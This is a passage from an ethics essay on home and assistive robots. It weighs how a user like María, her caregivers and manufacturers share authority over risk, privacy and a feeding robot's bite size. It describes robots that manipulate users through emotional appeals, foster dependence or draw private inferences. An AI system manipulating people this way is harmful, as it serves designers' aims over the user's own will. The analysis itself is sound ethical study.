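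The positions differ most clearly if María's memory declines, so that she no longer remembers agreeing to the robot and tells it to leave every morning. Perske's principle would reduce her share of risk as her abilities declined, but would not remove it. Someone who favors overriding her could treat her earlier agreement as her considered view and keep the robot. That is hard to defend under the committee's approach, which lets others interpret her will only when they can't find out what it is, because she expresses it every morning. However, she may be objecting to an unfamiliar robot in her kitchen and not to the alerts. A fall sensor on the wall might satisfy both her earlier and present wishes, so it makes sense to try one before anyone overrules her.

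Finally, suppose María gets a robot with an arm and turns off the setting that slows it near people, because the slowness bores her, and then her young grandson comes to stay. She may accept the risk of a bump for herself, but none of these positions gives her the right to accept it for him. The robot should slow down near him and can return to her preferred speed when he leaves. Visitors also have a claim to privacy. A home robot may record visitors who never agreed to it, and Andriella and colleagues treat the right of such people to have their data deleted as an unsolved problem. The warning light that the Norwegian wheelchair users suggested would help visitors too, as would a pause button that anyone can press.

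### Influence that users may not notice

In these examples, María knows what the robot is doing, but personalization can also change who decides without anybody noticing. Andriella and colleagues follow personalization through six phases, from a robot's design to its retirement, and look for the points where harm begins.

**Biased user models.** Suppose the robot sees María burn a pan and concludes that she can't cook safely. It suggests cold meals, she cooks less, and its prediction that she prefers cold meals comes true. A robot that checks only how well it predicts her behavior would count this as a success. Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots keep checking their assumptions by asking the user or occasionally offering something new, doing so more gradually with people who find surprises distressing. They distinguish bias from dehumanization, which means treating a person as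 only a profile and can happen even when the profile is accurate. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence so far of robots dehumanizing people.

They define **manipulation** as exploiting people's thinking or feelings in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's aims. Influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is open and leaves room to refuse. "It's time for the exercises you asked me about" meets those conditions. "Matthew will be so disappointed" probably doesn't, especially if the exercises were Matthew's idea. A company that judges the robot by how often people follow its suggestions may mistake manipulation for good performance. Manipulation matters for every argument that rests on respecting the user's wishes, since the robot may have helped to produce those wishes. The committee's warning about supporters who manipulate the people they support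 should also apply to robots.

**Dependence.** Andriella and colleagues mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without the robotic seal Paro. They worry that people may lose skills and confidence when a robot does too much, and then struggle if someone takes it away. Jang and colleagues would worry more about the care home's power to remove Paro than about the resident's attachment to it. The worries are connected because someone who can no longer manage without a robot has little power to bargain over its price, updates or withdrawal.

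**Loss of privacy.** Much of the harm comes from what a robot infers. María might agree to a microphone for voice commands without realizing that software could use her voice to estimate her mood or track her memory. A robot's behavior can also reveal private information to other people, for example by reminding someone about incontinence pads in front of guests. Andriella and colleagues want robots to tell users what they infer as well as what they record, and to let users choose different levels of sensing for different situations.

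Their framework draws on earlier research, workshops and debates among sixteen experts, so it describes how these harms could arise but not how common they are. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of existing studies, recommends moving beyond short laboratory tasks to long-term research in real settings. Slow changes such as lost confidence would be hard to see without it.

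One remedy Andriella and colleagues propose is to let users, the caretakers of vulnerable users and other people with a stake override the robot. But overriding a robot can mean overruling its user. If María asks for biscuits at midnight and Matthew cancels the delivery from his phone, he has overruled his mother. Andriella and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone with diabetes wants to eat many popsicles. They leave the answer to users, experts and ethicists working together, and warn that a robot that keeps overriding people's preferences will make them feel controlled.

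### Dividing authority over a risky meal

One division of authority would be consistent with most of these arguments. Users would set their preferences and decide how much risk to themselves to accept. Caregivers would give advice and use only the powers that users had granted them. Manufacturers would fix a small set of limits that nobody in the home could change. A user with swallowing difficulties who wants faster or larger bites from a feeding robot is a good test of all three roles.

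It helps to ask first what the user means by "faster". Moving the arm more quickly between the plate and a resting position needn't affect swallowing, provided the robot still waits for the user's signal. If the user is embarrassed because friends have to wait for the robot, that change may be enough. The dangerous requests are for larger bites and shorter gaps between them.

Suppose a swallowing specialist has explained the danger, and the user can describe it in their own words but still wants larger bites when friends visit. A user who understands the danger should be the one to choose. Perske's standard of normal risk is ambiguous here, because the bite is normal for everyone else at the table but much more dangerous than normal for this user. Users probably shouldn't have to stay within normal risk anyway, since nobody requires that of nondisabled people who climb mountains.

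A user who forgets each choking episode is a harder case. Others can remind them, discuss the matter at a calm moment rather than during a meal, and write down the user's decisions. If the user still can't remember the danger long enough to weigh it, the committee would continue to look for their will and preferences, while people who favor overriding would let a caregiver refuse. No robot design can remove that disagreement. Anyone who refuses should limit the refusal to bite size and leave the menu, the company and the rest of the meal to the user.

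If the user chokes, a caregiver may have to save them. That entitles caregivers to decide what they themselves are willing to do, such as whether to prepare larger pieces of food, but not what the user eats. If the user has only one caregiver, though, that caregiver's refusal can in practice determine what the user eats. Caregivers also have reason to be too cautious, because people will blame them for a death by choking but hardly ever for a year of dull meals. This is a good reason not to give them the final say whenever someone mentions safety.

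A user could grant a caregiver a specific power, such as letting his daughter stop the robot arm if he coughs. She might then stop it when he has only cleared his throat, and he might object. A stop of a few seconds does little harm if he can then restart the arm himself, but letting her keep it stopped until she feels calm does much more. The grant should therefore specify what triggers the power, how long a stop lasts and how he can revoke the power. He may be afraid to revoke it because he depends on her for so much else, so he should be able to do so through someone other than her.

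The division needs an addition for users who have never been able to grant anyone such a power in a way others could recognize. The people who know them best would have to interpret what they want from how they react to food, pace and company, and someone outside the household should review those interpretations.

If a manufacturer set one maximum bite size for everyone, it would either annoy people who swallow well or fail to protect people who don't. Fixed limits are easier to justify when they prevent injuries that happen too fast to correct, as the force cut-off and the emergency stop do. They are also easier to justify when they keep the user in control, for example by requiring a fresh signal from the user each time before the robot puts food inside their mouth. Users could still eat as quickly as they liked, but the robot wouldn't offer another bite to someone who was choking and couldn't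 signal.

Even that rule would overrule some users. A user who finds signaling exhausting might prefer bites at fixed intervals and accept the danger. If they can lean forward, the robot could offer food outside the mouth at those intervals, and they could decide whether to take each bite. If they can't, the manufacturer would be refusing them something they want. The refusal is easier to defend if a person can feed them that way instead, but that does little for someone who bought the robot to eat alone.

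A user who accepts one risk should not be treated as having accepted every accident. Andriella and colleagues ask whether the company, the provider, the engineers or the user who adjusted the robot should be responsible when it causes harm. A user who chooses larger bites accepts a greater chance of choking on a bite of that size, but hasn't agreed to a robot that misjudges the size or fails to stop when told to. A manufacturer shouldn't be able to use the changed setting as an excuse for either failure.
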